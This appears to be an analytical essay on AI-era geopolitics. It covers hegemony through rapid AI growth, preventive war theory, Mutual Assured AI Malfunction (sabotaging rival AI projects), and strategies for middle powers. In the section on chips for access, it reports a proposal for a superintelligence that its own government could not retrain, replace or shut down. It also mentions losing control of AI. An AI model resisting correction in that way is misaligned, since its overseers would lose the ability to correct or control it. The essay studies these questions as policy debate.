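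The argument depends mostly on speed, because the essay expects a company's AI to drive the company's own growth, much as Forethought expects for countries. The essay reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, doubling about every two months. It also considers a path from $10 billion a year in 2025 to tens of trillions in less than four years, which requires at least ten doublings, or one about every five months. In the example above, a rival growing at that rate would pass the others in six months. The essay argues that a hegemon would be much less likely if the same transition took ten years.

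Revenue is only a rough measure of power, because a rich company still depends on governments that can regulate it or seize its property. In the essay's judgment, the other actors' combined power is still greater. The essay suggests tracking companies by their revenue growth and countries by their share of the world's AI compute.

A commenter on the essay added that copies of one developer's AI can probably coordinate better than AI systems from different developers can. If so, AI would speed up a single developer more than a coalition that relies on several systems. Another commenter expected that in a fast transition the hegemon would be the developer and not its home country's government, if humans were in charge at all. The essay's author agreed that a faster transition favours companies over governments.

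### Did would-be hegemons fail because they slowed down?

To support its theory, the essay argues that Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan succeeded at first because they moved faster than their opponents could coordinate, and that they typically failed once their expansion slowed and their opponents had time to combine.

Napoleon's speed helped him at Ulm, but the third, fourth and fifth coalitions all formed while he was still expanding. Their members had time to ally but not to bring their armies together. After 1809 he fought no major war in central Europe for three years, yet no new coalition formed until he had lost an army in Russia, so a pause in his conquests was not enough to unite his enemies.

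In the Second World War, by contrast, the coalition formed before Axis expansion slowed. Germany and Japan were still expanding rapidly when their attacks brought in the Soviet Union and the United States. If they had moved more slowly, they might have kept one or both of these countries out for longer. The later slowdown gave the Allies time to mobilise.

Qin is the clearest counterexample. Its rise lasted 135 years, with many pauses, and its opponents used those pauses to attack each other. If Qi Haixia is right, Qin's slow advance even helped to keep them from uniting.

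The claim that extra time helps therefore holds only for members who already intend to resist and who gain strength faster than the rival does. Britain and France had several years to prepare for war with Germany, but they largely failed to gain strength faster than Germany did.

### What Britain, France and the Soviet Union knew

Hitler came to power in January 1933. Britain's official *History of the Second World War* dates the government's first review of its defence deficiencies to November of that year. The cabinet discussed the findings between May and July 1934, and the first defence White Paper followed in March 1935. A single government, which did not yet need any ally's consent, thus took 16 months to move from reviewing the problem to adopting a public programme.

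By late 1936 British ministers had good information about Germany's strength. *The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect* (Pischedda, 2022) shows that intelligence reports from that autumn described German air and land forces growing faster than Britain and its allies could match. In February 1937 the War Office estimated that the German army would add 15 divisions a year. Yet until March 1939 Britain planned to send only two ill-equipped divisions to a war on the Continent.

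Ministers were less certain about Hitler's aims. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) quotes Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, who wrote after Germany annexed Austria in March 1938 that this might or might not be the first step in an eastward expansion. By late August 1939 the foreign secretary, Halifax, could see no way of accommodating Hitler if he really wanted to annex land in the east. On Powell's reading, war came because Britain had learned enough to know it would not meet Hitler's demands.

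France had promised to defend Czechoslovakia but was unwilling to fight without Britain. It had too few young men to enlarge its army between 1935 and 1939, and it was short of money. Chamberlain, the British prime minister, noted in late 1937 that France was producing about a fifth as many aircraft as Britain.

The Soviet Union had also promised to help Czechoslovakia, but only if France did so first. It had no border with Germany, so its troops would have had to cross Poland or Romania, and both countries feared that Soviet troops would never leave. Britain and France did not invite the Soviet Union to the Munich conference of September 1938, where they agreed that Germany could take the Czech borderlands. Stalin suspected them of wanting Germany to turn east. When the three governments tried to negotiate an alliance in the summer of 1939, the talks stalled over passage through Poland.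 Hitler offered Stalin territory and a postponement of war, and Stalin accepted in August.

### Whether Britain was buying time

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, distinguish three reasons a state might make sustained one-sided concessions: to resolve a rival's grievances, to quieten a lesser threat so that it can concentrate on a greater one, or to gain time to rearm and find allies. They argue that Britain mainly wanted time. Its leaders understood the Nazi threat, thought the balance had already shifted in Germany's favour by 1936, and expected rearmament to reverse that shift by the end of the decade.

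Pischedda accepts that this was the aim but finds that Germany used the time better. He cites an index that combines military, industrial and demographic strength:

| Share of all great powers' capabilities | 1934 | 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 14% | 24% |
| Britain | 9.5% | 13% |
| Britain and France together | 19% | 18.5% |

Britain's share rose by about a third, but the figures imply that France's fell from 9.5% to 5.5%, so their combined share did not rise. Germany's share was growing at a rate that would double it every six or seven years. This was slower than the rates in the escape-velocity account, but fast enough for Germany to overtake Britain and France combined within about three years.

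The concessions strengthened Germany. When it took over the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, it acquired large stocks of weapons, an arms industry and raw materials. French divisions outnumbered German ones on the western front by 5 to 1 in 1938 but by only 2.5 to 1 a year later, while Germany went from three armoured divisions to six. The historian Williamson Murray concludes that Britain and France would have done better to fight in 1938, when Czechoslovakia still had its army and fortifications. This is plausible, though France's advantage in numbers would have mattered most if it had attacked, which Pischedda thinks unlikely.

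Pischedda explains the gap between plan and result by "competition neglect", the tendency to focus on one's own improvement and overlook that of competitors. Ministers considered Germany's existing strength when they asked what a war would be like now, but when they asked whether to wait, they thought mainly about the weaknesses Britain could fix. At a cabinet meeting on 22 March 1938, one minister asked, "Would the relative position be any better tomorrow?" and warned that control of central and eastern Europe might soon let Germany win a long war. His colleagues replied that the air force would at least have modern aircraft in two years. Simple miscalculation fits this record less well, because the government had its own intelligence reports that Germany was pulling ahead.

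The best evidence that waiting helped comes from Britain's air defences. Between Munich and the outbreak of war, Hurricanes and Spitfires largely replaced Britain's obsolete fighters, and Britain extended its radar system. Both proved vital in 1940. But Britain needed them so badly only because Germany had conquered France, and German fighters needed French airfields to escort bombers to London. The year's delay therefore made Britain better able to survive alone, but it also increased the risk that Britain would have to fight without France.

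Some writers doubt that buying time was the main motive. Bouverie (2019), in *Did Appeasement Allow the British Breathing Space to Rearm?*, notes that Chamberlain refused to speed up rearmament after Munich, although Halifax and others urged him to. *When states appease* argues that appeasement let Chamberlain reconcile security with his party's conflicting domestic priorities. Neither point rules out Ripsman and Levy's account of the earlier years, since a government can want time to rearm and then spend too little on rearmament.

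A coalition considering delay can ask itself the unnamed minister's question. It should estimate how strong each side will be when the delay ends, and count any concession twice if the rival can use what the coalition gives up, because the concession both weakens the coalition and strengthens the rival.

### Why the side that is losing ground may attack first

The strategist Jeffrey Record notes that American presidents have repeatedly drawn a simpler lesson from the 1930s, which is to use force early. That lesson has its own danger, because either side may conclude that it should fight before the balance of power turns against it.

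Powell's model explains how this can happen even when both sides know each other's strength and war is wasteful. Suppose a rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war today and a 70% chance next year, and that war destroys 20% of what the two sides are fighting over. If they fight today, the declining state can expect 56% of the original value (0.7 × 0.8) and the rising state 24%. Both would prefer a peaceful split that gave the declining state 65% and the rising state 35%. But next year the rising state could expect 56% from a war, so it would demand at least that much, leaving the declining state with 44% at most. The rising state would promise today not to do this, but nothing could hold it to the promise once it was stronger, so the declining state attacks now.

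If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state attacks when

Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share of the value that war destroys. When war destroys 20%, a shift of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. When it destroys 40%, the shift must exceed 67 points. Powell stresses that the change must be rapid as well as large. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate the other side for years before it becomes strong enough to stop.

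An advantage in striking first has the same effect, because a state that negotiates gives its opponent the chance to strike. With war again destroying 20%, no settlement is safe if a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it attacks first than when the other side does. A concession can also be dangerous if it transfers something of great military value, such as a mountain pass. Powell cites Czechoslovakia in 1938 as an example of bargaining over a source of military power.

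States that are losing ground to a fast-growing rival may attack while they still can. A dominant rival has the same reason to attack when a coalition is forming against it. Its position can worsen faster than it would through others' growth alone, since a treaty may combine several armies in a few months. The coalition's members are most exposed after the rival has learned of their plans and before they can fight together. Li Si's advice to the king of Qin rested on the same reasoning.

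A coalition can shorten this exposed period by preparing quietly and acting quickly once it goes public, but power then shifts more abruptly. Forming gradually gives the rival less to fear at any one moment but more time to interfere. Moving quickly is safer when the rival could win a quick war, and forming gradually is safer when it could not. In either case, the rival has less reason to strike if the coalition's forces can defend its members but are poorly suited to attacking.

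Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that the model predicts rising states will stay peaceful, because they gain by waiting, yet Germany and Japan were both rising when they went to war. A coalition that is still preparing therefore cannot assume that a growing rival will leave it alone.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies preventive reasoning to AI. It predicts that if one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, because the state could use the AI to dominate them or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks that degrade model training to physical attacks on data centres.

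Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. If every state expects a bid for dominance to be sabotaged, none should attempt one.

They point out that nuclear weapons once tempted people to similar measures. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, so these cases show that the temptation can be strong but not that states usually act on it.

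MAIM appeals to weaker states because it avoids most of the delay in forming a coalition. A single state with the necessary skills could act as soon as it saw the danger. But only the state that carried out the sabotage would risk retaliation, so each capable state has a reason to leave the sabotage to others.

### Detection, red lines and escalation

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Mazarr doubts that states would know when to strike. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, none of them an obvious threshold. Intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and a misreading could set off an attack.

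He also finds the threat hard to believe. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. And a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could prevent them from striking, so the threat might encourage states to hurry.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence, calling it a promising alternative to a race because each side slows the other down instead of speeding itself up. But it predicts that deterrence would delay advanced AI, not stop it permanently, and warns of military escalation. If developers protected their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

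*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates several of these objections. To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states make clear which steps would follow which provocations and build data centres far from cities. To make detection easier, they propose that states give each other some view into their data centres, and they note that satellites could easily see a huge government project. They expect that states will have to keep working on how to set thresholds and monitor rival projects as AI changes. These answers are reasonable for large, concentrated projects but weaker where progress comes from better algorithms or from computing spread over many sites, because neither would be so visible from outside.

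Mazarr proposes an alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also improve its intelligence gathering, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its infrastructure and society harder to disrupt. He argues that MAIM misreads the Cold War, when peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, not on a standing threat to attack first.

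The two proposals assume different speeds of change. If AI shifts power gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, then under Powell's model neither side has much reason to attack, and promises of restraint are easy to keep. Powell would expect states to break those promises if one side could gain a decisive lead within months. Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese officials do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching, but he acknowledges that this could change if a single clear threshold appeared.

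They also disagree about whether states should protect their AI infrastructure. Mazarr wants states to hide, disperse and harden it so that nobody can gain by striking first. Under MAIM, these measures would weaken deterrence, because rivals could no longer be confident that limited means would stop a bid for dominance. A state that protected its projects for purely defensive reasons could also look as if it were preparing such a bid.

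## Applying the conditions to states competing over AI

The United States and China lead in AI, and no other single state can match either. Middle powers, meaning states with economic or diplomatic weight such as Japan, Germany, India and Canada, can help one leader against the other, bargain with both or try to restrain both. The strength, unity and time they need depend on which they attempt.

### Shares of output, compute, models and chips

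At market prices, the United States produces about 25% of world output and China about 17%. Adjusting for China's lower prices, Rush Doshi's *Balancing a Bigger China* puts the Chinese economy 25 to 30% ahead of the American one, with twice the manufacturing capacity.

The American lead in AI itself is much clearer. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites an estimate that private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025, against a reported $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure.

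| | United States | China | Middle powers and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output at market prices | 25% | 17% | EU 18%, Japan 4%, Britain 3%, Canada 2%, Australia 1.5% |
| Compute | Five companies control about 70% of AI compute | With the United States, hosts about 90% of supercomputing capacity | About 10% of supercomputing capacity |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | South Korea 8 |
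| Strengths in the chip supply chain | Processors, design software | Refined minerals | Dutch lithography, Taiwanese chipmaking, Korean memory, Japanese materials |

The 70% figure comes from Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), and the 90% figure from *Capability club*, an essay for the European Council on Foreign Relations. The two figures measure different things, since American companies also own data centres abroad. The model counts come from South Korea's science ministry, as cited by Brookings, which adds that Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones.

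The five middle powers in the first row together produce slightly more than the United States. (The 15% that Davidson gives for the EU is closer to its share after adjusting for prices.) But everyone outside the two leading countries has only about a tenth of total compute. Middle powers therefore have to rely mainly on what the leaders need from them.

### Which supplies a superpower cannot quickly replace

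The smaller states' most valuable assets in the AI competition are in the chip industry. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips, as Chatham House notes in a study of middle-power strategies. Taiwan's TSMC is the largest manufacturer of chips for other companies, including Nvidia. South Korea is a leading producer of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI processors with data fast enough to keep them busy.

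*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by Amadori and colleagues, acknowledges that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could each delay a superpower's AI programme by refusing to supply it. But it predicts that superpowers will build their own supply chains within a few years.

A delay of that length could still matter. If a superpower had expected its compute to double every year, three years without new chips would leave it with an eighth of what it had planned. It would keep the chips it already had, though, and better algorithms could make up part of the loss.

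Countries that use this leverage by restricting exports tend to lose it. In 2019, Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own producers (Liu 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). Suppliers also don't fully control their own exports, because US export rules cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology.

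The dependence is mutual. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so the US government could delay it.

China has shown that supply leverage can work even against a superpower. Stanford FSI's *To Counter China's Scale, the U.S. Must Build Allied Scale* reports Doshi's view that Chinese pressure over rare earths in 2025 effectively forced the United States to reverse parts of its trade and export-control policy. China refines about 90% of these metals, and a single government decides whether to export them. The middle powers' chip assets belong to several countries, which would have to agree to use them together.

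### Four strategies and the seven conditions

Middle powers could join an American-led bloc against China. They could trade chips and political support for guaranteed access to American AI, and turn to China if Washington refused. They could sign a treaty to stop every state from building superintelligence. Or each could side with one superpower and hope that it wins and treats its followers well.

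| Condition | American-led bloc | Chips for access | Treaty | Siding with one superpower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined strength | Well above China's | Small, except in chips | Depends on whether chip suppliers join | The superpower's own |
| Growth | Ahead in AI investment, behind in industry | Leverage shrinks as the United States advances | Leverage shrinks as both superpowers advance | The follower falls further behind its protector |
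| Willingness to join | Allies distrust Washington | Several suppliers fear China more | Requires strong fear of superintelligence | Needs no agreement with other states |
| Division of gains | Allies want technology and markets | Each wants the best access for itself | All gain safety, but chip exporters pay most | The superpower decides |
| Resistance to splitting | China can offer trade or cut off minerals | Washington can make separate deals | Large rewards for leaving | The other superpower may make a better offer |
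| Joint command | The United States leads | None yet | Penalties fixed in advance | The superpower leads |
| Timing | Shipyards and factories take years | Before the United States can do without its suppliers | Before either superpower thinks victory is near | Better terms while the superpower still needs help |

### An American-led bloc against China

Doshi and the former US deputy secretary of state Kurt Campbell propose that the United States and its partners pool their economic, technological and military capabilities, because the United States alone can no longer balance China. They call this "allied scale". The partners are Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and the EU.

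Doshi calculates that this coalition has more than twice China's output after adjusting for prices, and spends more than twice as much on defence. Its lead is smallest in manufacturing, where it accounts for about half of the world total, against a third for China. If the members could use only two-thirds of their factories for common purposes, they would just match China.

Much of the plan therefore concerns making the members' resources usable. Japanese and South Korean shipbuilders, which are two to three times as productive as American ones, would help rebuild the US Navy's capacity. Taiwanese companies would build more chip factories in the United States. The members would raise common tariffs against Chinese overproduction and share export controls. If China put economic pressure on one member, all would respond, as NATO's members have promised to do after an armed attack. This would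 make it harder for China to deal with the members one at a time.

The most serious objection concerns the coalition's leader. President Trump has raised tariffs on allies, threatened to seize territory from a NATO member and set higher tariffs on India than on China. Doshi acknowledges this but replies that the alliance system has survived earlier shocks, including the Vietnam War and the invasion of Iraq. He suggests rebuilding trust through small projects and then a larger bargain, in which allies invest in American industry in return for access to American technology and markets.

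The earlier shocks are only partly reassuring, because the disputes over Vietnam and Iraq concerned policy towards other countries, whereas a threat to take an ally's territory makes the protector itself a danger. Under Walt's theory, such a change in perceived intentions would weaken the alliance even if American power stayed the same.

The plan also requires some members to give up bargaining power. Chip factories in the United States would make the bloc less vulnerable to a war over Taiwan, but would also make Americans less dependent on Taiwan. An ally that moves its most valuable industry before it has a firm promise repeats Chu's mistake of making its concession first. It could instead tie each new factory to a guarantee that takes effect at the same time.

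### Chips and support in return for access to AI

In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its models Mythos and Fable. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had announced that governments and institutions in 15 partner countries would get access to Mythos, its most advanced model (Winter-Levy and colleagues, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

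A month before, in a post for Forethought, Tom Davidson had proposed a way for middle powers to protect themselves. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence, probably leaving other countries far behind. But he thinks the contest with China is uncertain enough that the United States needs its allies' help, so they can ask for frontier AI (the most capable systems available) in return. He wants them to get the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces.

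Access to AI might be enough to keep these countries economically important, because most of the factories, workers and expertise that AI needs to create value are outside the United States. If competition between AI companies also kept prices down, much of the gain from AI would go to people and businesses in other countries.

To secure access, Davidson suggests that middle powers:

- host data centres for AI companies in return for guaranteed access
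- use so much American AI that companies would lose heavily by cutting them off
- invest in the leading AI companies
- support American foreign policy
- build a relationship with China, so that they have another source of advanced AI

The middle powers would back their side of the bargain by threatening to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington refused access. Davidson admits this is far outside what governments now consider acceptable, but he thinks that could change as they realise how much AI matters for their security.

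Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, agrees that the chip-supplying countries have real leverage but calls using it "economically suicidal". Washington could also retaliate. According to Brookings, it might attach conditions to exports of advanced processors, tighten cloud contracts, use security ties to discourage participation or impose tariffs on semiconductors. Brookings advises middle powers against using their supply-chain positions as weapons, since this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid.

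The countries with the most to withhold can least credibly threaten to side with China. China claims Taiwan. Japan and South Korea rely on American protection against powerful neighbours, which in Frendem's theory is a strong reason not to change sides. The Netherlands is farther away, but a country that makes a threat alone is easier to punish than a group that makes one together.

China might welcome the approach. Wang's *In the age of AI sovereignty anxiety* reports that a Chinese academic has urged Beijing to make its products indispensable to middle powers. These countries can use China as a fallback without sending it chips, because it costs them very little to download Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can run. As long as the best open models remain close to the frontier, this fallback weakens any American threat to cut these countries off.

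Winter-Levy and colleagues call the gap between the best AI systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". Losing access to the best systems does little harm when the premium is small, but could be disastrous when it is large and AI is advancing quickly. The United States also has its strongest reason to restrict access under those latter conditions. Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that control over scarce supplies is useful in almost every future they consider, and most useful in the dangerous ones.

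The United States could break even a successful bargain once superintelligence made allied help unnecessary. Davidson proposes letting the allies install "kill switches" in American data centres, so that they could destroy the centres if Washington withdrew access. The switches would work like collateral, but no government would readily give foreign states the means to destroy its most important infrastructure.

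If the allies' leverage ran out anyway, Davidson would want superintelligence to refuse to help the United States attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become much richer than everyone else, and Davidson thinks the restriction might be a small sacrifice, since ruling other countries is not an important American goal. But he sees a serious difficulty in making the restriction binding, because Americans would have to be unable to retrain the AI, replace it or destroy the computers it runs on. That would mean permanently handing over political and military power.

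Other countries would also struggle to check that the promise was binding. They would need to know more than how a company trained its AI, including whether people and other AI systems could together overpower that AI. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. He expects a more gradual handover, with no clear point at which it becomes irreversible. Because middle powers lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead, he wants them to start now by asking to see the rules that govern powerful AI in the US government.

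### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Amadori and colleagues regard superintelligence as too dangerous for any state to build. In a second paper, they propose a treaty that middle powers could start without either superpower. The treaty would use pressure to supplement a system of inspections such as the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

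Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If a state continued dangerous research, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then with targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The treaty would specify beforehand which step followed each violation. It would also recognise the most dangerous research as an imminent threat, so members could claim a right of self-defence against it.

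The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both world output and world population, so early signatories would avoid provoking a superpower while they were still few. Acting in unison would also spread any retaliation across all members.

The population requirement is harder to meet than the output requirement. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia have about 28% of world output but only about 9% of the world's people. India alone would add nearly 18 percentage points to their share of population. Without India, these countries would need something like Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together to meet the population requirement.

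Neither requirement concerns chips. The EU, India and Britain could bring the treaty into force even if Taiwan, South Korea and Japan stayed out and kept supplying the superpowers. A coalition with 20% of world output would also have a smaller economy than the United States, so it would depend heavily on having supplies the superpowers could not get elsewhere. Adding a threshold based on shares of advanced chip and equipment production would fit the treaty's purpose better, though it would give the main suppliers a veto.

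MIRI, a research institute whose technical governance team wrote the inspection plan, argues that such an agreement can work without every country joining, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could detect and deter violations. Middle powers could not form such a coalition alone, because American companies run most of the world's AI cloud services. The argument therefore applies better to a coalition that includes the United States.

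Leicht objects that the treaty is an all-or-nothing strategy with no way to back out and large rewards for members that defect. Washington could offer one important supplier secure access to AI, military protection or lower tariffs. One of the treaty's authors has replied that heavy penalties for leaving could help. He also expects bribes to fail with governments convinced that even the best outcome of a race would end their own state. He may be right, but no government has yet shown this conviction by signing such a treaty.

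Sanctions also might not stop a state that expects total victory. Suppose isolation would cost a superpower 30% of its output for five years, equivalent to 1.5 years of output, and winning would double its output for the next 50 years, a gain of 50 years' output. If it valued present and future output equally, the superpower would continue despite the sanctions whenever it thought its chance of winning was above 3% (1.5 ÷ 50).

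Fear of losing control of the AI changes the calculation much more than sanctions do. If losing control would destroy the superpower's whole output for the same 50 years, the superpower would continue only when its chance of winning exceeded its chance of disaster by more than three percentage points. A government that thought winning and disaster equally likely would gain nothing by racing, even without sanctions. But one that expected its rival to build superintelligence anyway would have less reason to stop.

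Amadori and colleagues accept that even complete isolation might not deter a superpower that believed superintelligence was near, but argue that early adoption could make the harsher measures unnecessary. They add that sanctions might at least slow the superpowers down while middle powers prepared military deterrence. An embargo can also work by making the superpower less likely to succeed. In the first example, the economic losses alone would not stop the superpower, but an embargo that also cut its chance of winning from 10% to 2% would.

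Military deterrence also has weaknesses. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* notes that some middle powers could threaten to use nuclear weapons. But they could not define precisely which AI research would trigger an attack, and they would have no smaller steps to take first, so the threat would be very unreliable. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that leaders might not commit to using force, but adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce the rules.

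Verification is another obstacle. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether states would accept the monitoring a ban would need, and compares such proposals to plans for international control of atomic energy after the Second World War. The treaty's trade penalties would give states a reason to accept inspectors, but members would still have to agree on what the inspectors had found before they could escalate together.

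### Siding with one superpower

In the strategy that *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the "Vassal's Wager", a middle power allies with one superpower and hopes that it reaches superintelligence first. For the wager to succeed, the superpower must also keep control of the AI and avoid a major war. Even then, nothing would compel it to respect its ally's sovereignty.

Suppose a superpower has a 50% chance of winning the race, an 80% chance of keeping control, an 80% chance of avoiding war and a 70% chance of respecting its ally afterwards. If each figure assumes success in the previous steps, siding with it succeeds about 22% of the time. Staying neutral carries some of the same risks, because a neutral state also needs the winner to keep control and avoid war. At the same odds, neutrality would succeed equally often if the winner, whichever it was, respected neutral states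 35% of the time. Siding with a superpower is therefore the better choice only if winners treat their supporters much better than neutral states.

The best argument for aligning with a leading AI power is that it has practical benefits even if nobody ever builds superintelligence. Chatham House describes how the United Arab Emirates used its money, energy and location to gain access to advanced American models and a place in Stargate, a large data-centre project. Aligned states also avoid the cost of developing everything themselves. For a country with a dangerous neighbour, alignment may be the most sensible choice.

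The same study warns that allies have few options if the superpower's priorities change. It recommends a written agreement on access, enough domestic expertise to switch suppliers, and an exit plan. These safeguards make the wager more like Davidson's bargain. But they offer limited protection if the superpower becomes strong enough to ignore its agreements, which is the case Amadori and colleagues consider.

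Refusing American and Chinese AI is also risky. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a state that adopts foreign systems exposes itself to data theft, service cuts and worse terms of trade, while a state that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily. Chatham House suggests hedging between suppliers, as Japan does by combining American computing and models with its own Japanese-language AI. Hedging costs more, requires considerable expertise and may make every supplier suspicious.

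Britain's situation shows why governments are reconsidering how much they rely on the United States. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that relying only on close ties with the United States looks less and less sensible, because American technology may come with more conditions than allies expected.

### What middle powers had agreed by December 2026

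Most of the agreements are declarations, and the United States leads the largest of them. Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI, had 24 signatories by September, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. Despite its importance in chips, Taiwan had only observer status in January, according to Varghese (2026), in *Pax Silica*.

| Agreement | Participants | What they agreed |
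|---|---|---|
| AI opportunity declaration, June 2026 | 35 countries, led by the United States | To promote AI, with less emphasis on restrictions |
| Security partnership, October 2026 | Britain and Canada | To share information and best practice, and explore coordinated tests of AI models |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Governments including France, Canada and Japan, plus AI companies | To share information and warnings, without legal obligation |
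| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | The United States and nine partners | To protect supply chains and set up working groups |
| EuroHPC | 39 states, including Canada since October 2026 | To buy and share supercomputers, with a budget of €8.2 billion |
| Framework Convention on AI, 2024 | Council of Europe and other states | Legal duties for states that ratify it |

The June declaration appears in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), and the British and Canadian agreement appears in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) lists the nine partners in San Francisco as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. India's signature matters for the proposed treaty because including India is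 the easiest way to reach the population threshold, and India has now moved closer to Washington.

The Paris Call is nearer to an independent middle-power effort, because France led it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere also joined (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). Signatories promised a common way to compare risk assessments and early warnings of serious incidents. But Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor quoted in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, expects the Call to fail without regulators to follow it up.

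EuroHPC does pool resources. It owns 14 supercomputers, including Jupiter in Germany, and Canadian researchers and companies can now apply to use them, as BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* reports. Canada gains a lot from this access. Jupiter ranks fifth in the world, while Canada's best machine ranks 95th, according to Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*.

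The EU also plans up to seven much larger data centres, which it calls AI gigafactories, but Brookings does not expect the first ones to operate until about mid-2028. They would combine up to €10 billion of public money with at least €20 billion from private investors. That €30 billion is about a twentieth of what the five American companies expect to invest in 2026. Leicht has estimated that an allied project to build a competitive frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years.

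Canada has invested $1.6 billion in Cohere, which is effectively taking over the German AI company Aleph Alpha. The takeover combines Canadian and German expertise in one company, but the money comes from Canada alone. Canada has also suggested an international "technology stability board" to regulate AI models, based on a body that oversees financial risks. This was still a proposal at the end of October.

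Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, identifies the Council of Europe convention as the first legally binding international instrument on AI. The convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. None of the agreements in the table obliges members to withhold chips from a superpower or to help a member that has lost access to frontier AI.

Washington may already be trying to stop middle powers from organising separately. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, that would tell the 35 signatories of the June declaration that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with its own. The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation founded in July. Kazakhstan had joined both that organisation and Pax Silica. But the wording is broad enough to cover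 a coalition independent of both superpowers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

Brookings recommends using government purchasing to build such a coalition. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so 1% of that would be €20 billion, twice the public money planned for the gigafactories. Japan, South Korea and European countries could promise to buy AI from each other's companies for hospitals, power grids and railways. Buyers in these areas care about legal control and reliability as well as price, and the members can offer industrial data for them that American and Chinese companies lack.

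Members would get access to shared computers and technology in proportion to what they contributed. Large spending decisions would need a supermajority, so that no single country could dominate or block them. Brookings compares two earlier European projects, Airbus and the cloud project Gaia-X. Airbus had its own budget, clear responsibility for making aircraft and binding orders from customers. Gaia-X had many participants and standards but little capital and no single body responsible for a product, and it never produced a serious competitor to the American cloud companies.

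### Whether a stronger coalition would make war or racing more likely

Davidson wants middle powers to become stronger, but gives reasons why this might make the world less safe. Having more states with significant power could lead to more wars and more pressure to develop dangerous technology quickly or to hand control to unreliable AI. Keeping biological weapons from spreading would be harder with more states to supervise. Even warning governments about superintelligence could speed up its arrival, because some would respond by trying to build it.

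*The Closing Window* adds that an agreement to restrain AI is easier to reach while two states dominate its development, since each can bring in its allies. If middle powers built their own frontier models and became less attached to either side, more governments would have to agree to it. This objection applies most directly to a joint frontier-model project, and less to a coalition that bargains for access or buys AI for hospitals and railways.

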